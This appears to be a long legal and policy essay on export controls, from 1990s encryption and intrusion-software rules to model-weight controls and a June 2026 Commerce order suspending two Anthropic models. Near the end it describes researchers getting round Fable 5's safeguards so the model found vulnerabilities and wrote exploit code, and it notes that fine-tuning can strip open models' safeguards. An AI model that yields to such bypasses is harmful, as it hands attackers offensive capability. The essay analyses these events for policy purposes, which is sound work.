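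The commercial cost of export controls better explains why packaged software was released from them. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Selling weak encryption abroad and strong encryption at home was expensive, and it showed foreign customers that they were getting the worse product. In 1996 an expert panel convened at Congress's request recommended making 56-bit products easy to export. Most of its members had security clearances. Tech Monitor reported the panel's warning that the United States could lose its lead under tight controls.

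When Vice President Gore announced the new policy in September 1999, he was running for president and needed Silicon Valley's support. Congress was also applying pressure, though it was divided. A bill to loosen the rules had passed through five House committees, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the armed services and intelligence committees had approved much more restrictive versions.

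The commercial losses were hard to dismiss because a customer refused by an American company could buy from a European one. Washington tried to prevent this through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls. In 1998 it persuaded the other members to control mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits. But each member decides how to apply the common list, and European governments became less cooperative after reports that an American-led surveillance network was intercepting commercial traffic. In June 2000 the European Union freed encryption exports among its members and close partners. The United States announced similar treatment for those countries in July and put it into effect in October with another Bureau of Export Administration rule. The European change explains this second round of loosening, but the evidence suggests that the first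 resulted mainly from industry's losses and the politics around them.

By Diffie and Landau's count, the controls had succeeded for forty of their fifty years. They argue that the rules kept strong encryption scarce even inside the United States, because companies preferred to build one version of a product that they could also sell abroad. Companies had reason to obey because they had products to sell, but the rules had much less effect on people who gave their software away.

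Encryption remains on the control list, under ECCNs such as 5A002 and 5D002. Companies now export most commercial encryption products under a licence exception, some of them after a BIS review. Exporters still need licences for embargoed countries and for some sensitive sales, such as network infrastructure for certain foreign governments. Since 2021, people who publish encryption source code have had to notify the government only if the cryptography is non-standard.

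### Intrusion software and the Wassenaar Arrangement

Wassenaar has 42 members, including Russia but not China. A government proposes a new entry for the common list, national experts negotiate the wording during the year, and the members adopt it at a meeting in December only if none objects. Each country then has to write the entry into its own law. Correcting a badly worded entry takes another full round of negotiation. Agreement became harder after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. By 2024 the United States and several partners were adopting matching controls on items such as quantum computers without waiting for the whole group.

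In December 2013 Britain and France won agreement to control exports of surveillance equipment and tools for "intrusion software", following reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments. The entry on intrusion software defined it as software that evades detection or defeats a device's protections, and that either extracts or changes data or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside. The entry covered the systems that create, operate and deliver such software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

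BIS proposed its version in May 2015. It would have required a licence for every destination except Canada, with a presumption of denial for products that exploited flaws unknown to the software's maker. Security researchers objected that defenders do much the same work as attackers. An analyst in Boston who found a flaw in a German router and wrote a short program to prove it could be exploited might have needed one licence to send the details to the manufacturer and another to show them to an Indian colleague at the next desk. Companies also use attack tools to test their own networks. Google said it would have needed thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands.

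*Trading Emerging Technologies* (Jones, 2021) describes how industry opposition forced the United States to withdraw its plan and renegotiate. In 2017 the Wassenaar members narrowed the entry to tools for creating, commanding or delivering intrusion software, and exempted technology shared to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack. BIS issued its own rule in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. A licence exception now covers most exports. It does not apply to many government buyers in countries of concern, or when the exporter has reason to know that the tool will be used on a system without its owner's permission.

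The revisions based the control less on the software's features and more on who would use it and why, because the same program can be used to test a network's security or to steal from it. This change was sensible, but it leaves exporters to judge buyers' intentions. When Washington acted against the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group in November 2021, BIS put the company on its Entity List, which makes exports to named foreign parties subject to a licence, rather than using the new entry.

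### Neural networks for satellite images

In 2018 BIS asked for comments on fourteen broad categories of emerging technology it might control, including AI. Its first control on AI software, in January 2020, was far narrower. It applied to software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network (a type of AI system suited to images) to analyse geospatial imagery such as satellite pictures.

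The software also had to provide a graphical interface in which a user could mark examples of an object, such as a vehicle, adjust those examples to a common scale, colour and rotation, train the network on them, and find the object in new images by matching its rotational pattern. Since all four features were required, a developer could presumably escape the control by leaving out the graphical interface. BIS imposed the control without other countries and for one year, under a procedure for items that it hopes to add to a multilateral list, and renewed it in January 2021.

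The security entrepreneur Dave Aitel attacked the rule for containing no numbers. In *We Need a Drastic Rethink on Export Controls for AI*, he says that a good control gives industry a measurable limit, such as the size of the features on a chip. He considers only the fourth feature in the rule at all distinctive, and points out that the same code could analyse medical scans without falling under the rule. He thinks that the more uses a technology has, the less a control on any one of them achieves.

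This last point is his strongest, and it applies more strongly to general-purpose models than to image software. The demand for a numerical threshold is less convincing. The threshold for encryption went out of date within a few years, and Nvidia designed chips to get around the ones for chips. A threshold makes a rule easier to follow, but regulators still need to find a quantity that tracks the danger, and neither Aitel nor BIS proposed one for this software.

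### How far AI resembles encryption

Opponents of controls on AI models often cite the encryption controls of the 1990s. EFF, which supported Bernstein's lawsuit, argues that restricting access to models raises the same constitutional concerns as restricting encryption did. But encryption mainly protects its user, whereas a capable model can find weaknesses in other people's software and help exploit them. Encryption harms a government by hiding things from it, which can be serious when the user is a foreign army or a terrorist. A model with strong offensive skills could, if its safeguards failed, give a hostile actor real advantages against financial systems and infrastructure, even according to a Lawfare essay that opposes export controls on AI.

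Intrusion software is therefore the closer precedent for models with strong hacking skills. Controls on both have drawn the same main objection. EFF cites an open letter in which security experts warned that the June 2026 controls on two Anthropic models kept defenders from using the best tools to find and repair flaws. The 2017 solution would be hard to copy, however. Wassenaar's members could exempt vulnerability disclosure because it is a recognisable activity, but a model provider that sees a request to find a flaw in some code often cannot tell whether the customer owns the code.

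Advanced AI also takes far more resources to make than encryption software did. One student wrote Snuffle, and one programmer wrote the first version of PGP, whereas training a leading model takes thousands of scarce chips. A government can therefore find the few companies able to do it and deal with them before they release anything, which officials could not do with encryption. This advantage lasts only while the weights stay on the company's servers. Once a developer publishes them, copies spread as easily as PGP did, and foreign developers such as DeepSeek publish theirs without needing American permission. Running a large model still takes substantial hardware, unlike running PGP.

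### Are model weights speech?

If the First Amendment protects weights as it does source code, a licence requirement for publishing them faces the objections that Bernstein raised. BIS created a control on weights, ECCN 4E091, in January 2025 but abandoned it that May, before companies had to comply. No court ruled on whether it was constitutional.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) that most such challenges should fail. He observes that programmers write source code for one another to read, whereas training produces weights as billions of numbers that even an expert cannot understand by reading. He compares weights to object code and argues that their main purpose is to instruct a machine. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) reaches the same conclusion and treats sharing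 weights as conduct.

One reply is that weights do convey information, since researchers study them to learn how a model works. Rozenshtein answers with legal scholar Orin Kerr's point that taking a padlock apart is also the best way to learn how it works. If that made the padlock speech, almost every object would be speech. This is a good answer to the claim that all weights are expression, but it is weaker when a scientist publishes a small model to demonstrate a finding, which resembles what Bernstein was doing with Snuffle.

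The deemed-export rule covers source code but excludes object code, as the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. A government that calls model weights object code to defeat a free-speech claim would therefore find it harder to argue that showing them to a foreign employee is an export.

Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, bases a different argument on what models produce. He relies on the right to receive information and on companies' right to make editorial choices, which he thinks extends to selecting training data and setting a model's guardrails. Rozenshtein concedes that a limit on sharing weights could violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model, but he considers this a minor problem because most people use models through the cloud. This reasoning depends on users keeping cloud access, so a rule that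 restricted both weights and API access would be more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than a rule on weights alone.

Even if courts treated weights as speech, *Junger* suggests that a well-supported control could survive. The government would have to show that the danger is real and that the control reduces it. The second point would be difficult to show if an equally capable model were free to download from abroad, so foreign availability would be evidence in a constitutional case as well as a policy argument. The Ninth Circuit's procedural objections would also apply, since ECRA still shields most BIS decisions from judicial review and an is-informed letter can impose a licence requirement without published standards.

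In June 2026, the company Legion LegalTech sued over the Anthropic order, which gave a court the chance to consider some of these questions. Legion dropped the suit once the government let access resume, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a page from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented the company. As with Bernstein, the restriction changed before any court had settled them.

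## Can a trained model or its output be a controlled export?

US export law covers software and technology as well as goods, so a company can export a model by copying a file to a server abroad. In January 2025 BIS used this authority to issue the first export control on model weights, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. A model's answers raise a separate problem, because a user abroad might get controlled information from a chatbot whose weights never leave the United States.

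### The entry for model weights

The new entry, ECCN 4E091, covered unpublished weights of models trained with 10²⁶ or more computational operations. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) counted later fine-tuning towards this total, but not collecting and preparing data. Companies needed a licence to send the weights to any country. BIS would presume approval for 18 favoured partners, including Britain, Germany and Japan, and denial for everywhere else. The rule was strict because anyone who obtains the weights can copy them with an ordinary computer, so a single leak could be permanent.

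Suppose an American developer wanted to keep a copy of its newest model in Warsaw to serve Polish customers faster. Poland was not a favoured partner, so the developer would have needed a licence to use a Polish company's data centre, and BIS expected to refuse such licences. It would not have needed one to use its own data centre there or a Japanese company's, because a licence exception covered companies headquartered in the United States or a favoured country, wherever they operated outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries.

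The exception required the facility storing the weights to meet security conditions set out in three paragraphs of BIS's guidelines for data centres, according to AGORA's copy of the regulatory text, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025) notes that the guidelines as a whole drew on federal cybersecurity standards. Companies had until January 2026 to comply with the three paragraphs, but BIS abandoned the rule before then.

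BIS also extended the foreign direct product rule to weights. A model trained in Abu Dhabi on Nvidia chips could therefore need a US licence before its developer sent it to a third country. If American cloud companies helped a customer from outside the favoured countries train such a model, they were supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export it.

The E in 4E091 classifies model weights as technology, whereas a D would have classified them as software. By choosing E, BIS brought weights under the deemed-export rule, which excludes object code. It then exempted employees of companies based in the United States or a favoured country. Without that exemption, an Indian engineer at a San Francisco laboratory might have needed a licence to work with the weights.

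When BIS dropped the rule in May 2025, the Commerce Department said the requirements "would have stifled American innovation", according to Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that a November 2026 rule formally removed the controls on weights along with the rest. No company had to apply for a licence under 4E091, so there is no record of how well it would have worked.

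### Training compute as a stand-in for danger

An exporter cannot tell how dangerous a model is by looking at the file. BIS therefore used training compute as what it called a "reasonable proxy" for performance. It relied on research showing that models of a given design generally improve as developers train them with more compute. A common approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of training operations, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or a thirtieth of the threshold. Reaching 10²⁶ would take about 29,000 H100s running for 100 days, if each sustained 400 trillion operations a second.

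A compute threshold lets developers know early whether they will need a licence, because they set a compute budget before training begins. They can test a model's abilities only once there is a model to test. BIS chose 10²⁶ operations because models below that level were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers, so controlling them would have achieved little. Government experts also expected the next generation to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

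A fixed compute threshold weakens over time because developers keep learning to do more with the same compute. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations in January 2025 would take about 1.5 × 10²⁵ by November 2026. The threshold would have let through more capable models each year, just as encryption at the 56-bit limit became easier to break each year.

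Computing power used at run time weakens the proxy further. A model can often solve harder problems by working through many intermediate steps, or by making many attempts and keeping the best one, and none of this computation counted towards the threshold. Five days after BIS published the rule, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model built by training V3 to reason at length before answering. R1 was much better than V3 at mathematics and programming, yet its training still took far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A developer might also use a large model to write training data for a small one, and 4E091 arguably didn't count that compute either, since it excluded the collection and curation of data.

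Someone who obtains a small model and wants thousands of copies to reason for hours still has to buy or rent chips, and the chip controls restrict that directly. These controls therefore partly fill a gap in the control on weights, but they do little about a user who needs only a single good answer.

The EU's AI Act uses compute more cautiously. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, but lets the developer argue otherwise. This seems the better approach, because compute is a good basis for choosing which models to examine but a much worse guide to what they can do. BIS recognised this limitation and said that it would consider better measures as they appeared.

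### Why BIS exempted open models

4E091 did not apply to published weights. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. It concluded that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for now. Small research groups used them to study safety and defend against cyberattacks, and small companies had built products on them, such as translation software. The exemption also covered a fine-tuned open model if the extra training was limited, generally to 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

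A second exemption, which followed from the first, was meant to excuse closed models weaker than the best open one. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a model when a better one was free. But the wording excused models trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best open model. If an open model reached a high level of capability with few operations, a competitor that had used 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations to reach the same level could still need a licence, even though anyone could download an equivalent model.

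The Warsaw example shows the larger gap. The developer would probably not get a licence to give its weights to one Polish company, but it could lawfully publish them for everyone, including the Chinese military. *The Open Weight Paradox* compares this to restricting access to a factory while the blueprints are online, and argues that nobody has found a workable solution. NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that advises on telecommunications policy, had already warned in its 2024 report on open models that hostile users can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it.

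The exemption for published weights was still defensible in January 2025. Few American companies had a commercial reason to publish weights that had cost them hundreds of millions of dollars, and a licence requirement for publication would have invited a First Amendment challenge like Bernstein's. But the case for the exemption depended on open models staying well behind closed ones, which the United States does not control.

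### How far behind are open models?

The lag between open models and the best closed ones has shrunk. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the lag at four months. The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months that July, but only for cyber tasks.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has compared Chinese open-weight models with American ones. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026. In July, CAISI found GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, comparable overall to an Anthropic model released about six months earlier. Also in July, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, overtook two leading American models on a major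 coding leaderboard. Moonshot had promised to publish the model's weights.

These figures measure somewhat different things. A programming leaderboard is weak evidence of a model's knowledge of pathogens, and an average across benchmarks can hide a longer lag in one dangerous skill. All of the figures probably understate the lag behind the most advanced models, because companies use some models internally before releasing them. Even so, every estimate from 2026 is under a year.

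If the lag is four months, a foreign buyer denied an American model's weights can download something similar about four months later. Each controlled model would also have dropped out of 4E091 after roughly the same period if BIS's exemption for weaker closed models had worked as intended. A seller that waited three months for BIS to decide on a licence would lose most of the model's commercial lead.

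A four-month delay can be useful if software companies have access to the new model and use the time to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything as good. Delay is less useful against a threat that has no quick repair, such as instructions for making a pathogen. Export controls imposed by one country can slow the spread of a dangerous ability, but they cannot stop it while developers elsewhere publish comparable models.

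In Anthropic's statement on open-weight models, Dario Amodei argues that governments should test powerful models, whether open or closed, and that testing would have to be global and include China to be effective. US encryption controls ran into the same difficulty of needing other countries to take part. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it would benefit from restrictions on free competitors, though the proposal applies to its own models too.

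### When an answer counts as technical data

The Commerce Department's regulations control "technology", meaning information necessary to develop, produce or use certain listed items. The State Department's arms regulations control "technical data" about weapons in much the same way. Neither definition depends on whether a person or a machine produced the information. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* concludes that a chatbot's answer can therefore be a controlled export.

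If a user in Brazil asks an American chatbot how a jet engine works, the answer is not controlled, because it repeats what is in textbooks and the regulations exclude published information. The user might then ask for a process to cast single-crystal turbine blades, which the Commerce list covers. If the model repeats a published paper, the exclusion still applies. But the answer may be controlled technology if the model combines scattered findings and fills the gaps with its own reasoning to give a complete process that nobody has published. Giving the answer to one user does not publish it, even if anyone can use the chatbot.

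The Law Reform Institute tested whether AI models already produce controlled technical data. Working with an expert who used to classify items for the State Department, it asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions about several categories of weapons, without trying to get round the models' safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category. The institute did not build anything to check that the answers were correct, and it has kept the categories secret to avoid helping others. The test therefore makes it plausible that the legal problem exists, but it is weak evidence that these models could help a weapons programme.

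According to *Just Security*, the company that develops and runs a closed model is the most likely exporter, since it decides who gets access and what safeguards to install. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so a company could be liable even if a user tricked the model into answering. BIS's 2009 opinion on cloud computing offers only limited protection, because a chatbot, unlike rented computing capacity, may give users technology they did not have before.

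Applying the law to each answer would be extremely difficult. When Boeing ships a part, it knows what the part is, who is buying it and where it is going, and it can spend weeks classifying it. A chatbot company would have seconds to determine whether an answer falls under a technical entry on the control list, whether anyone has published the same information, and the user's nationality and location, which users can lie about. If a service gave 100 million answers a day and one in a million contained controlled information for a user who needs a licence, it would commit 100 violations a day, probably without noticing any of them.

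A model that refused every question near a controlled subject would avoid most violations, but the control lists cover so much of aerospace, electronics and manufacturing that engineers and students would lose a useful tool. Foreign users could turn to Chinese models. *Just Security* proposes that the agencies concentrate on the most sensitive subjects, accept that no filter is perfect, and consider what foreign models can already provide. This is sensible, although the agencies would have to say which subjects matter most without giving adversaries a list of what the models know.

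The problem is easier to manage inside AI companies. Foreign employees may use unreleased models that are more capable than the public versions and have fewer safeguards, which creates a risk of deemed exports. But companies know who their employees are and can log their use, restrict their access and train them in the rules, as universities and defence contractors already do under technology control plans.

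BIS could also try to avoid classifying answers by controlling access to the model itself, as it did with two Anthropic models in June 2026.

### What catch-all controls already forbid

Unpublished American weights can still fall under catch-all export controls after the removal of 4E091. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that for more than thirty years these rules have prohibited unlicensed exports of any US-origin item if the exporter knows that it will help someone develop or make missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Deliberately avoiding the facts does not exempt an exporter.

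Another set of rules bars American citizens, residents and companies, wherever they are, from supporting such weapons programmes, even with foreign or freely available technology. An American engineer who used DeepSeek's open weights to help a foreign laboratory design a biological weapon would break these rules, even though BIS has no control over the weights. In December 2022 Congress let BIS restrict support for foreign military, security and intelligence services in the same way.

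CSET argues that these rules avoid the First Amendment problem because they restrict conduct rather than the release of information. The argument is persuasive when applied to an engineer working with a weapons laboratory, but less so when applied to someone whose only "support" is explaining or publishing something, particularly since the regulations define support to include almost any help.

Catch-all controls would clearly stop a developer from customising a model for a missile institute. They are much less effective against misuse by strangers, because a chatbot company usually doesn't know who a user is or why the user is asking, and it doesn't break a catch-all rule without that knowledge. Reading suspicious conversations may give the company the knowledge that makes it liable, but if it never reads them it risks being accused of wilful blindness. BIS could reduce this uncertainty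 by stating what monitoring it expects and being lenient with companies that follow this guidance.

The controls also do not cover a foreign company that supplies a foreign-made model to a foreign buyer, unless BIS has another basis for jurisdiction, such as American technology in the product. They do not apply to domestic activity that involves no foreign person either. For example, an American who uses a model within the United States to plan an attack does not violate export controls by doing so, though they may commit several other crimes.

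### The European rules

The EU controls dual-use exports through Regulation 2021/821, which applies directly in every member state. National authorities issue the licences. The regulation's main control list, Annex I, mostly follows Wassenaar and the other international export control groups. An update in late 2025 added quantum computers, some advanced chips and more chipmaking equipment. The updated list had no entry for the weights of general-purpose models and no threshold for training compute.

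A specialised model could still come under an existing entry. For example, Annex I includes software specially designed to create, command or deliver intrusion software, so an exporter might need a licence for an AI system built for that purpose. A general-purpose model that is good at hacking is not specially designed for it. Publication also matters, because Annex I generally does not control software or technology that is in the public domain.

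The catch-all clauses extend controls to unlisted items. Article 4 requires a licence for such an item if the authorities tell the exporter that it may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or for use in illegally exported military goods. An exporter that already knows of such a purpose must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence. Article 5 adds a similar rule for unlisted cyber-surveillance items that may be used for internal repression or serious human rights violations. A French developer that wanted to send a custom model to a foreign missile programme would therefore need a licence once the authorities intervened.

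Under the regulation, making controlled software or technology available electronically to people outside the EU is an export. Offering them controlled weights for download from a server in Paris would count. API access fits the definition less well because the customer receives answers rather than the model. But an individual answer might contain controlled technology, and European companies would then have the same trouble as American companies in identifying users and classifying answers.

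European law has no general equivalent of the deemed-export rule or the foreign direct product rule. A laboratory in Munich can usually show its model weights to a foreign employee without an export licence, and the EU does not claim jurisdiction over a model trained in Abu Dhabi merely because the chips were made with European machines. A member state could still add weights to a national control list on grounds of public security, as the Netherlands did with some chipmaking machines in 2023. Other member states could apply that list to their own exports but would not have to, so a developer with offices in several countries might be able to export from one with looser rules.

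## What did the June 2026 export order on two Anthropic models show?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic in a private letter that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Within hours Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. The order took effect far faster than a published rule could have. But it relied on a reading of export law that contradicts BIS's own guidance, and the government withdrew the order before any court could rule on it.

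### From release to recall

Anthropic released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which the company says is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards meant to block this use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public version.

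The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. It required a licence to send either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Under the regulations, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order therefore covered a customer in Lyon, a German student in Boston and Anthropic's engineers on work visas.

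Anthropic knew who its engineers were, but it could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, because an internet address does not show citizenship. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and it disabled both models for all users that evening.

Lutnick eased the order on 26 June. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that Anthropic could again supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list, and that foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could use it. These were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

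Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) dates the model's return to 1 July and mentions no earlier one. Some websites had wrongly reported that Fable 5 came back around 18 or 19 June with nationality checks. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) corrected its own report of an early return, noting that Anthropic's status page still listed both models as suspended on 22 June.

### Two grounds for one letter

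BIS normally uses is-informed letters to control exports to particular buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that BIS has, for example, told makers of chips and chipmaking equipment that they need a licence to supply specific customers in China, and has often followed such letters with public restrictions. In these cases, the supplier knows the customer and can hold back the next shipment. Lutnick's letter instead named two products and covered every foreign person in the world. He cited two legal powers for the order.

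Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. One way to do this under the statute is to inform a company that it needs a licence. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before (Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). The power suits a new and possibly dangerous model.

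The difficulty is that ECRA sets out a process for deciding which technologies count as "emerging", involving several departments and public comment. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked Lutnick whether he had followed it, in a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026). He could reply that Congress allowed interim controls for cases that cannot wait. But "interim" may equally refer to the period between identifying a technology and writing a permanent rule, in which case the process has to come before any interim control.

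The other power, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, avoids this problem. It lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user, or be used for military intelligence, in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The item does not have to be on the control list, which mattered because BIS had stopped enforcing its only list entry for model weights.

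The danger Commerce cited fits Section 744.22(b) better than the order's scope does. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

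The best defence of the worldwide scope is that a control limited to a few countries would be easy to evade. An intelligence officer in Beijing could open an account and claim to be in Toronto. BIS used similar reasoning in November for chips going to Malaysia, but it could cite trade patterns and smuggling cases. Lutnick published no comparable evidence about the models, and he also applied the requirement to close allies.

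### Is using a model an export?

Both powers cover exports, re-exports and transfers, so the order also depended on whether using a model counts as one of these. When the customer in Lyon asks Fable 5 a question, she receives text, and the model's weights stay on the server. Tech Policy Press describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, law professor Rozenshtein (2026) calls the order's legal framework at least "facially plausible". He thinks export law fits weights most easily because they are the technology itself. But a control on weights would not affect ordinary users, who never receive them. Commerce could restrict those users only by controlling the model's answers or by treating access itself as an export, and Lutnick's letter did the latter.

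BIS's own guidance suggests otherwise. Its opinions that cloud services fall outside the export rules are still on its website. In a 2016 rule, it explained that a "release" has to reveal the technology to the foreign person, and that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release. Someone who chats with Fable 5 does not see its weights, architecture or code. The pending Remote Access Security Act also implies that Congress would have to extend BIS's powers before the bureau could control such access.

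BIS's later conduct is further evidence. If renting a model over the internet were already an export, renting a chip over the internet would probably be one too. But in November BIS tied its rule on foreign data centres to the export of the hardware, which suggests it did not want to depend on the June theory.

Commerce's most interesting possible reply is that giving access to a model might amount to releasing its technology slowly, if enough answers let a competitor rebuild much of the model. In this process, called distillation, a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of copying its models' abilities in this way. The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation to recovering source code from object code, which is possible but laborious, and which does not bring object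 code under the deemed-export rule. Distillation is also a reason to limit bulk use by suspicious accounts, and requiring a licence for each person who asks a few questions would add little protection against it.

Mayer Brown notes that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would count as technology only if they were required for some other item, and Lutnick did not identify one. The regulations' definition of technology does list "models" among the forms technology can take, but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier and was not about AI.

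Anthropic might also have argued that the regulations exempt publicly available software. The Harvard Law Review essay calls this argument plausible. It seems weaker than the argument about access, because Anthropic had offered the public a service without releasing the software.

Treasury's sanctions powers would have suited remote access better in one respect, since its Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services. But the emergency-powers statute behind those sanctions exempts "informational materials", which might include a chatbot's answers. Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

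Together, these points make the order defensible as applied to foreign employees who handled the weights, but doubtful as applied to everyone else, who made up almost all the people it affected.

### A grave failure or a narrow one?

The events behind the letter began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of the findings and contacted Anthropic.

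David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI czar, said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had shown that the bypass could produce a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. The government then issued the order "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware's account of his post. IAPP cites a Politico report of tense calls between Amodei and officials including Lutnick and the Treasury secretary. A White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

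Anthropic disputed how serious the failure was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, the company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which had exposed minor, already known flaws. It said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped test the safeguards for thousands of hours before release, and that none had found a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release.

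Anthropic later reproduced Amazon's findings with other models. It reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit demonstration. If this is right, withholding Fable 5 did not deprive Chinese intelligence of the ability Amazon had demonstrated.

Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but it has some outside support. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and saw a copy of Amazon's findings, said they involved prompts designed for defensive work and no mass exploitation. More than 80 security executives and experts also asked the government to lift the order, though some of them presumably wanted to use the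 models. The government has published no evidence of its own, so Anthropic has the stronger case about what the bypass exposed.

Officials could still have had a good reason to worry. Only safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal bypass. A small failure three days after release might have meant that a larger one was close, and comparisons with weaker models do not rule that out. But this reasoning would apply to any very capable model with imperfect safeguards, and Anthropic argued that such a standard would stop all new releases across the industry.

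The government lifted the order on terms that fit the narrower view of the failure. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. It fixes one weakness but cannot show that no universal bypass exists. According to Anthropic, government researchers at CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did think the old safeguards were that strong, its view is hard to reconcile with an emergency recall.

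It is harder to tell whether Amodei refused to act, because Anthropic did not answer Sacks directly in either of its two statements. Both accounts could be largely true, since Anthropic might well have declined to withdraw its main product that day if it considered the finding trivial.

The dispute over Fable 5 also does little to explain the order on Mythos 5. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards by design, and only vetted partners could use it, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards did not make Mythos 5 more dangerous. Commerce could have feared that a partner would pass on its access, but Lutnick described no such case.

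Some observers suspected the export order was retaliation. In February and March the administration had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called the record behind that decision "slim" (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the export order, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. But on 26 June OpenAI limited access to its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. A grudge against Anthropic is therefore a less complete explanation, although a request is much milder than an order backed by criminal penalties.

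### What Congress and the court found out

The House Foreign Affairs Committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, about the order at a hearing on 14 July. In his prepared statement, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), he asked for money to raise the number of enforcement positions from 299 to 669 and did not mention Anthropic. An is-informed letter is attractive to a short-staffed agency because the company that receives it does most of the enforcement.

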